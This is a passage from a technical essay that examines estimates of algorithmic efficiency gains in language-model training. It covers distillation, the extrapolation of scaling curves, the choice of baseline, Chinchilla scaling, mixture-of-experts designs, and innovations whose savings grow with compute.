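| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three text collections | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7× in training compute |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | Capability across benchmarks | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | 6× in training compute (range 1–50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, line-fitting | A narrow band of capability | 6 to 12 models per band | 10× in training compute (range 2–400×) |
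| Scher | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Cheapest models to train, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× in training compute |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on one of five benchmarks | Cheapest models to run, since 2023 | 13× in running cost |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Models with known prices | 5–10× in running cost, about 3× from algorithms |

Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, gives a broader estimate in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the total training compute needed to reach a given performance, including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess could easily change. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho finds it hard to see how the modest differences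 between their architectures could explain that. He points to better data and to innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

### Why followers can progress faster than leaders

Once a leading laboratory has reached a new level of performance, its rivals can train on its model's outputs, either by distillation or by having the stronger model write synthetic training data. Estimates of training compute normally count only the rival model's own training run, not the compute that went into the stronger model, so the whole difference in compute between the two models looks like software progress.

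Distillation can keep reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed score for years, as long as the best models keep improving. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example in reply to a commenter who thought distillation would bring a single jump, after which small models would improve only in step with large ones. Byrnes imagines one developer distilling an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distilling a newer, better Claude into one with 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. If the best models stopped improving, these reductions would eventually run out.

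It is unclear how much distillation adds to the measured rates. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes distilled models, its estimate falls from sixfold to fivefold, so there is no sign of a large effect. However, companies seldom disclose distillation, and the researchers think even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, since followers will use whatever stronger models they can get. That is reasonable for catch-up, but an estimate of how far the leaders will advance should exclude them.

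Followers also benefit from knowing that a performance level is attainable, which makes the effort easier to justify, and sometimes the leader's methods leak or are published. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than it needs because its developer was trying to get there first, so later developers can save compute simply by avoiding the excess. Grok 3 seems to be an example.

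Frontier progress could nonetheless be the faster of the two when measured in compute. Suppose extra compute improves the best models only slightly. Matching even a modest improvement with the old recipe would then take an enormous training run, so the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain would be large. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a yearly improvement of 0.297 is equivalent to using six times as much compute when k is 0.168. If k were half that at the frontier, the same improvement would be equivalent to using 34 times as much. The best model would improve by the same amount in either case, but a forecaster looking only at the multiplier would think progress had sped up.

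The frontier's rise is easier to observe. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. This is good evidence that a new kind of post-training moved the frontier, but it doesn't isolate algorithmic progress there, because developers also used more compute for training and for answering questions.

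### What the measured savings consist of

Byrnes doubts that recipes have improved at anything like the rates usually cited, if "recipe" means the learning algorithm. He credits the Transformer with a huge gain and says the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data was also important. He estimates that everything else since 2018 adds up to a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, account for a factor of two or three of that gain.

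Byrnes sorts the remaining progress into four kinds. Some innovations let models handle much longer texts, which he thinks is important but can't quantify. Engineers also keep tuning software to particular chips, which saves money, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time. Better data includes distillation and material written by paid experts, and he thinks distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in running costs that *The Price of Progress* attributes to algorithms. Finally, reinforcement learning, image input and tool use make models more useful in ways that he doesn't think can be explained as efficiency gains.

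Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure involves double-counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed, it buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the speed to 40% of the maximum. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company records a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an outsider also counts all the new chips as added compute, the forecast counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes also finds the implied total of 3,000-fold or more over seven years implausible. Several commenters pointed out that Amodei had described the current pace, not the pace since 2018, and had cited a rate of only 1.68-fold a year from research published in 2020. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

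Other replies led Byrnes to change his numbers. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 in which chips ran at between 30% and 55% of their maximum, so tuning had mostly kept pace with growing clusters. In response, Byrnes rewrote his account of tuning. The same commenter noted that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Byrnes's main source, had tested only a few innovations. DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot had since used many others, including an optimizer called Muon that the commenter thought gave about a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from a 3- to 5-fold gain to a tenfold gain. One of the paper's researchers answered that these innovations came after the period it covers. Another commenter suspected that the paper's experiments were too small to reveal the full benefits.

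The most important disagreement is over whether post-training counts as an efficiency gain. A commenter argued that reinforcement learning does, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The published rates differ partly because only some of them include such gains. Benchmark scores reflect both post-training and better data. The threefold figure from Ho and colleagues excludes post-training, and better data probably helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text.

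Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), tuning (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they would account for a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes acknowledges that the split is guesswork, and it concerns a level of performance that OpenAI had reached by 2019.

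## Can efficiency be measured at a level no model has reached?

Efficiency can't be measured at a level no model has reached. A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute that an old and a new training recipe need to reach the same performance, so measuring it takes a training run with each. Both runs may exist for a level that models passed years ago. When a new model sets a record, only the new recipe's run exists, because nobody has reached that level with the old one, and above the record there is no run with either recipe.

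Matching a new record with the old recipe is hard because it can take more compute than any developer has used. Suppose a record model took 10²⁵ FLOP and its recipe is ten times as efficient as the previous one. The old recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, ten times the largest training run so far. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a run that large would become possible about 17 months later, and a larger gain would mean a longer wait. By then, a developer would have little reason to spend its biggest training budget on an outdated recipe.

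Epoch AI points out that data on existing models don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled GPT-4 up tenfold with the techniques of the time. Every estimate of efficiency gains at the frontier therefore depends on extrapolating some training recipe's scaling curve beyond its last data point.

### Two calculations for the same pair of recipes

Davidson imagines a company that trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He describes two ways to calculate how much the recipe improved.

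The first is the calculation behind effective compute. The company extends the 2025 recipe's scaling curve until it matches the 2026 model, at 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives a gain of about 3.3. It has no 2025 run above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has extended the curve tenfold.

For the second calculation, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe, using 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5. This still requires extending the 2025 curve past its last point, but only by a factor of 2.5. The company also learns how much better the 2026 recipe performs when both use 10²⁵ FLOP, a comparison that requires no extension.

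The first calculation measures how much compute the better recipe saved on the model the company actually built. The second estimates how much the recipe would have helped if the company's compute had not grown. Davidson wants the second figure for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, in which compute would hardly grow, although he expects the correction to be small. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the first method.

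Here the new recipe's advantage grows with compute, so the share of progress attributed to it depends on whether compute or the recipe is counted first. If the two recipes had parallel curves, the order wouldn't matter. Going from the 2025 model to the 2026 model is equivalent to using ten times more compute with the old recipe. Counting compute first splits this into a factor of 3 from compute and 3.3 from the recipe. Counting the recipe first gives 2.5 from the recipe and 4 from compute, because tripling the compute is worth more with the better recipe. Both orders are valid, so on a logarithmic scale the recipe accounts for 52% of the progress if compute is counted first and 40% if the recipe is.

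Neither figure gives the gain for 2027, either. If the company next plans a run with 10²⁶ FLOP, it will have to extend the 2026 curve as well as the 2025 one.

### How far researchers extend the curves

Published estimates often extrapolate much further than Davidson's example does. According to Epoch AI, the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* inferred a total saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and other models trained with up to 10¹⁸. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and explains that the researchers were short of compute. The final experiments in the revised paper took three days on eight GPUs.

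The revised paper extends its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The curves fit the experiments closely, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but a close fit at small scale doesn't guarantee a good prediction at large scale. The researchers calculated that if the gap between the two recipes' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. They expect tuning and the choice of data to cause more error than the curve-fitting.

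Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in extrapolated loss causes a large error in estimated compute. The LSTM's exponent is 0.067, so if the extrapolation overestimates its reducible loss by 5%, the estimate of the compute it needs to reach a given loss roughly doubles.

Ho and colleagues warn against the same step in their own work, doubting that the yearly trend behind their 22,000-fold figure holds across very different scales. Some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, and some recent ones may do little for small models. They add that early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of compute, so a saving of this size would be missing from the data even if it were real. This is a reason not to treat its absence as a refutation, but it doesn't make the figure more reliable.

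Ho and colleagues plot the combinations of model size and data that would match the performance of GPT-2 or Chinchilla. They draw the curves only within a factor of 1,000 of each model's actual size and amount of data because they don't trust them any further. Even this limit is generous, since changing both by a factor of 1,000 changes compute by a factor of a million.

Extrapolation has misled developers before. In 2020 an OpenAI team used small models to work out how to divide compute between a larger network and more data. Its advice and the corrected advice of 2022 give about the same results near 10²⁰ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer who followed the 2020 advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the 2022 advice. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models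 in the original experiments.

### The choice of baseline

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the older recipe used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

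The Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so the gap between them widens as compute increases. At 63% a year, the measured gain would grow more than elevenfold in five years, even if nobody improved the recipe.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group where Davidson works, explains that a forecaster who starts from a recipe older than the Transformer may mistake the Transformer's growing lead for a steady supply of new algorithms. In the earlier version of the paper's estimates, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months, if compute grew as it really did. If compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so a baseline chosen just after the switch would give a far lower rate still.

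The zero growth rate may also be wrong. It is based on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs halve the compute needed at every scale, but Forethought cites two later papers in which the saving is larger and grows with compute.

Comparing each year's recipe with the previous year's, as in Davidson's example, avoids a distant baseline. This would show one jump when Transformers replaced LSTMs, and then no gain for larger runs of the same Transformer. Multiplying the yearly gains wouldn't necessarily give the total saving over the first recipe, because each applies at a different level of performance. But they would be more useful for predicting the next model, because its developer already uses Transformers and can't gain from that switch again.

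### Saturated benchmarks and smooth loss curves

To find how much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one, researchers need a test that shows when two models perform equally well. But Epoch AI says benchmarks saturate too quickly to capture long-run trends. Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark, but models trained with the old recipe may all score close to zero on it, which leaves no curve of score against compute to extrapolate. Composite scales link old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but these links are estimates.

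Loss is a better measure in this respect. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But a smooth loss curve doesn't show which tasks will become possible at the next level, because loss is an average over a whole text, and a task may require getting every one of many steps right. Suppose a model's error rate per step falls from 5% to 2% and then to 1% as its loss declines. On a 100-step task that fails if any step is wrong, its success rate would rise from 0.6% to 13% and then to 37%. To predict that increase, a forecaster would need to know how the error rate depends on loss and how many steps the task takes.

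Post-training makes the prediction even harder. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but even a perfect forecast of o3's loss would have missed what reinforcement learning added. According to Lorica, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 22 points lower on a capability index.

Loss trends can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extrapolating the first line would have given only a seventh of the later rate. Both lines plot loss against date rather than compute, so they don't show whether the change came from better training recipes or larger runs.

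### Predicting a run before training it

A developer can test an extended curve by using it to predict the result of a larger run before that run finishes. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a loss curve to models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it accurately predicted the model's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve.

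Some tasks were less predictable. The hindsight neglect test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 did very well.

Meta made a similar forecast for Llama 3.1 405B. It predicted the model's score on a set of school science questions by extrapolating from much smaller models over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The forecast was slightly too low.

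These are good reasons to take extended curves seriously, at least when a company has designed its recipe to scale predictably. But each forecast tested the curve of only one recipe. An efficiency gain depends on the curves of two, and usually nobody checks the old recipe's curve. A full test would predict the difference between the recipes at a large amount of compute, then train a model with each at that amount.

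### Running the missing comparison

Researchers have run a comparison of this kind on SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" from 2020, in which researchers ran solvers from the early 2000s on modern hardware and solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software helped roughly as much as two decades of better hardware. Running the old solvers on modern hardware let the researchers measure directly how they performed with more computing power, without extrapolating from a curve.

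Karpathy did the opposite with neural networks in 2022, when he rebuilt a 1989 handwriting recogniser at its original size with modern training techniques. Its error rate fell by 60%. This resembles Davidson's second calculation because it uses the new recipe at the old scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models using various combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Losses are hard to compare across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, and better architectures and training methods had improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

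That is slower than the central estimates of roughly threefold to twentyfold a year that other researchers infer from released models, and it comes from experiments that held compute fixed. However, 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 190 times less than GPT-2 used, and the experiments leave out companies' secret methods and all post-training. Patel and Han think the gains from data could be smaller for large models. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so small experiments may also miss the most important gains.

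A large company could afford larger experiments with old recipes. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take about 9,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 210,000 for gpt-oss-20b. An LSTM would probably use the chips much less efficiently, because it processes text one piece at a time, but even ten times as many chip-hours would be affordable. That run would directly test the 3,360-fold estimate, which implies that the newest recipe in the paper could match the LSTM with 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

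A fair test would require tuning the LSTM properly at that size, because a badly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer look better than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that the field took years to work out how to scale Transformers, and that LSTMs have received far less attention. Still, the test would replace five orders of magnitude of extrapolation with a measurement. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

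AI companies could resolve more of this question by publishing results from scaled-down runs of their new recipes. In Davidson's example, the extra run would take a third as much compute as the 2026 model. Runs at several smaller sizes would take less compute and show whether the gain was growing or shrinking with scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, argues for publication because AI companies hold the data needed to settle these questions. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli estimates that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion would occur, more than all the other quantities in his model combined.

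## Which innovations save more compute as training runs grow?

The Transformer (compared with the LSTM) and the 2022 rule for balancing model size against training data both save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. Mixture-of-experts designs probably do too. Most other changes to language models since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion at any size, at least in small experiments. The few innovations whose savings grow with compute matter a great deal for the frontier because they are worth most to the developers with the largest training runs.

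Much of the evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which MIT researchers published in November 2025 and later revised. The revision changed most of the numbers, but commentators often quote the old ones.

### Small changes to the Transformer

The MIT team began with ablations, which are experiments that swap one component of a recipe for an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. The revised version reports these savings:

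| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the formula applied inside each layer (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of marking the order of tokens (sinusoidal to rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler formula for that rescaling (layer normalization to RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the learning rate | under 1.05× |
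| Newer optimizer (SGD to AdamW) | 1.67× |

Each of these gains is far smaller than the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues estimated. The MIT team also noticed that papers introducing an innovation tend to report larger gains for it than later papers that test it alongside other innovations.

The separate gains don't multiply, either. The team tested this with a "Retro" Transformer that combined an older activation function, token encoding, normalization method and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer needs 3.55 times less compute than this older one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. With the step from the LSTM included, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than an actual Model T because nothing else in it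 suits the engine. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7-fold, which is much closer to the prediction. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined three other changes in a model of about 50 million parameters and measured a 3.48-fold gain, just short of the 3.65-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. How much gains overlap therefore seems to depend on which changes a developer combines. A forecaster who multiplies published gains together could still be far off, by almost a factor of three in the LSTM comparison.

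### Transformers and LSTMs

To see how gains change with scale, the MIT team trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same collection of web pages. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to about 20 million. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a curve to the best losses reached with 10¹⁶ FLOP or more.

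The modern Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and a loss of 4.4 with 29 times less. This growth matches their scaling exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which imply that the saving rises as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the saving. The LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach 4.4 as to reach 5.3, which multiplies the saving by 3.6, from 7.9-fold to nearly 29-fold.

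Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at about 60-fold. The MIT team's curves show a saving of that size when the LSTM uses roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the two estimates may differ only because they apply to models of different sizes.

The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. If that difference is real, the modern design's advantage grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8-fold over a millionfold increase. The team treats the changes since 2017 as scale-invariant, which seems a fair approximation. The curves for the optimizers SGD and AdamW were also nearly parallel, although training with SGD was less stable.

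The experiments show that the Transformer's curve is steeper but not why. One likely reason is that an LSTM reads a text one token at a time and has to keep everything useful in a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer's attention mechanism can compare each token directly with any earlier one in the passage. As a model improves, more of its remaining errors may involve links between distant words, which an LSTM has more trouble tracking. But the MIT team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which limits how large this effect could be.

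Sanderson and colleagues emphasise instead that a Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM processes them one at a time. A Transformer can therefore keep thousands of processors busy, which made very large training runs practical. But parallel processing saves time rather than operations, so it can't by itself explain a gap measured in FLOP.

Earlier studies differ on whether architecture changes how steeply loss falls with scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. Another compared ordinary Transformers with Transformer-LSTM hybrids and found little difference in how loss fell with more data. Most theoretical work has treated the exponent, which sets the slope, as a property of the data, which would make it hard to change through architecture.

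### Balancing parameters and data

In 2020, OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network, an approach known as Kaplan scaling after the paper's lead author. The 2022 Chinchilla paper corrected this advice, recommending that the amount of data grow about as fast as the network.

The MIT team calculated the gain from the correction using the Chinchilla formula for loss:

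L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one term only by increasing the other.

With 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2020 advice gives a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training data. The limited number of parameters adds 0.03 to the loss, and the limited data adds 0.31. The 2022 rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which changes these contributions to 0.10 and 0.12. Their sum, the reducible loss, falls from 0.34 to 0.22. A developer following the 2022 rule would need about 18 times less compute to reach 0.34.

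By the same formula, the saving is 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, disappears near 10¹⁹ and reaches 18-fold at 10²⁴. The formula's exponents stay the same, but the saving grows because, under the 2020 advice, data increases only in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. This is too slow, so the data shortage worsens as budgets rise. At very large budgets, the shortage accounts for almost all the reducible loss, which then falls with an exponent of about 0.076, compared with 0.154 under the 2022 rule. On a graph of loss against compute, switching to the 2022 rule therefore looks much like moving to a steeper curve, even though nothing about the network has changed.

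This gain is estimated from a formula fitted to Chinchilla-era models rather than measured by training large models both ways. Each developer can also make this correction only once. But it clearly helps at the frontier, because a developer who had followed the old advice would waste the most compute on its largest training run.

### The reconstructed total

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the MIT team's revised total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The correction contributes 3.7-fold, which leaves about 340-fold for the switch. Everything else contributes about 2.7-fold, including a twofold gain that the team assumed for mixture-of-experts models.

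| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Gain at 5.3 predicted by multiplying separate gains | 16.66× | 21.7× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of the total from the two scale-dependent changes, on a logarithmic scale | 89% | 88% |

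The 21,400-fold total for 2025 that Forethought quotes also comes from the first version, which attributed 91% of it to the two changes. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, still gives 6,930-fold. The totals differ a lot between versions, but the share from scale-dependent changes is nearly the same.

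The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total. Their figure may be too high, or the reconstruction may be missing innovations. Even if scale-invariant innovations explained the whole difference, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for about 71% of the larger total.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer sends every token through the same feed-forward blocks, which hold most of its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with a set of parallel networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, those used for each token. Developers can therefore greatly increase the total number of parameters by adding experts, with little extra compute.

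The MIT team didn't test such models. It based its flat twofold gain on earlier papers, most of which showed a gain of about twofold or less. In the revised version, the team acknowledges that newer designs may save more compute as training runs grow, but leaves them out because they came after 2023.

Early research had suggested that the gain shrinks with scale. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, compared 168 models with different network sizes and numbers of experts. Adding experts lowered the loss at every size they tried, but by less as the underlying network grew. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size.

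*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) argues that this fixed amount of data explains the result. Mixture-of-experts models need more training data before they become competitive. If the data stays fixed while the networks grow, both kinds of model become badly undertrained, which hurts the dense ones less. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best amount of data for each kind, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute. They also split the experts into smaller ones and let the router choose more of them, giving it more ways to match experts to a token. They estimate that such a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the advantage exceeds 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

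These estimates come from formulas fitted to more than 100 small training runs of mixture-of-experts models with at most 3.7 billion parameters in total. The formulas may be unreliable at large scale because their loss floor is 0.47, while the studies of web text that the MIT team reviewed estimated floors between about 1.7 and 2.0. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formulas predict a loss of 1.37, which is below every floor in those studies. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but if the formulas' floor is too low, their predicted loss will keep falling when it should level off. This error would affect the 40-fold figure most.

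In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues found smaller gains that also grow. Their team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group trained more than 300 models using up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To make the comparison fair, they first found the best learning rate, batch size and balance of model size and data separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They then varied the share of experts active for each token. At every compute budget, the loss kept falling as they reduced this share to 0.8%, the smallest they tried. For a given share, the saving over a dense model grew with compute.

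Their fitted formula predicts a saving of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. For that design, the saving grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would be roughly 4.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, far below Krajewski and colleagues' 20-fold figure.

Tian and colleagues also tested the prediction directly. They trained a mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active), and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used less than a seventh of the compute, yet finished with a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on a range of tasks. This is only one pair of models, but the dense one took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, over 100 times more than the largest runs used to fit the formula. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of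 the gain at that scale than any extrapolation from small models.

A saving of around sevenfold at 10²² FLOP therefore looks more believable than 2-fold or 20-fold for recent designs. It is less certain whether the saving keeps growing at frontier scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law and not its exponent, in which case the saving would stay flat. Most studies also vary only the experts, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out, so they may not compare the best version of each design.

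If the MIT team had assumed a sevenfold gain that grows with scale, its total for 2023 would be about 11,800-fold, and scale-dependent innovations would account for about 97% of it. Cost falls by less than FLOP, though. A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory to hold all its experts, and the chips have to exchange more data to route tokens.

### Tests at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly when a lot of compute is used. From published results, they estimate that the compute-dependent gains are 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. Among the compute-independent innovations, rotary encoding and layer normalization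 each give a gain of about 1.7-fold.

The largest gains on this list come from methods that the researchers call compute-dependent. But each estimate compares models at one scale or a few similar ones, so it can show that a gain is large but not that it grows with compute. The Transformer's 20- to 50-fold gain, for example, is estimated from the translation systems in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller Transformer in that paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and the larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, about one-eightieth of what GPT-2 used.

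That seems to conflict with the team's claim, in its Epoch AI article, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Henry Josephson, who wrote the article, also guessed that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The Transformer may well save far more compute in today's largest runs than it did in 2017, but its inventors didn't need a run that large to see that it worked.

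The Chicago team also ran its own experiments, training versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. It calculated by what factor each method reduced compute compared with the unmodified model. A figure below 1 means the method needed more compute.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
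| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as support for their framework, because the compute-dependent methods did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. But multi-query attention is a poor test of this, because its purpose is to make a finished model run faster. It lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored information, so the model keeps less in memory while generating text. In the paper that introduced it, training took about the same time per token as with standard attention, while generating a token took 3.8 microseconds instead of 46. Such a method can become more valuable as models grow without saving any training compute.

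The figures for sparse attention are inconsistent. In the larger model, the lowest loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, after the same number of training steps. The model with sparse attention must therefore have reached 3.542 in fewer steps. By the team's formula, that means a gain above 1, but the published gain is 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model doubled in size, which would support the framework better than the published gain does.

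Two sizes about a factor of two apart are too few to establish a trend, and the gains that the team calls compute-independent also changed considerably between the two sizes. The experiments didn't include a mixture-of-experts model or compare Transformers with older designs, so they don't test the innovations with the largest estimated gains.

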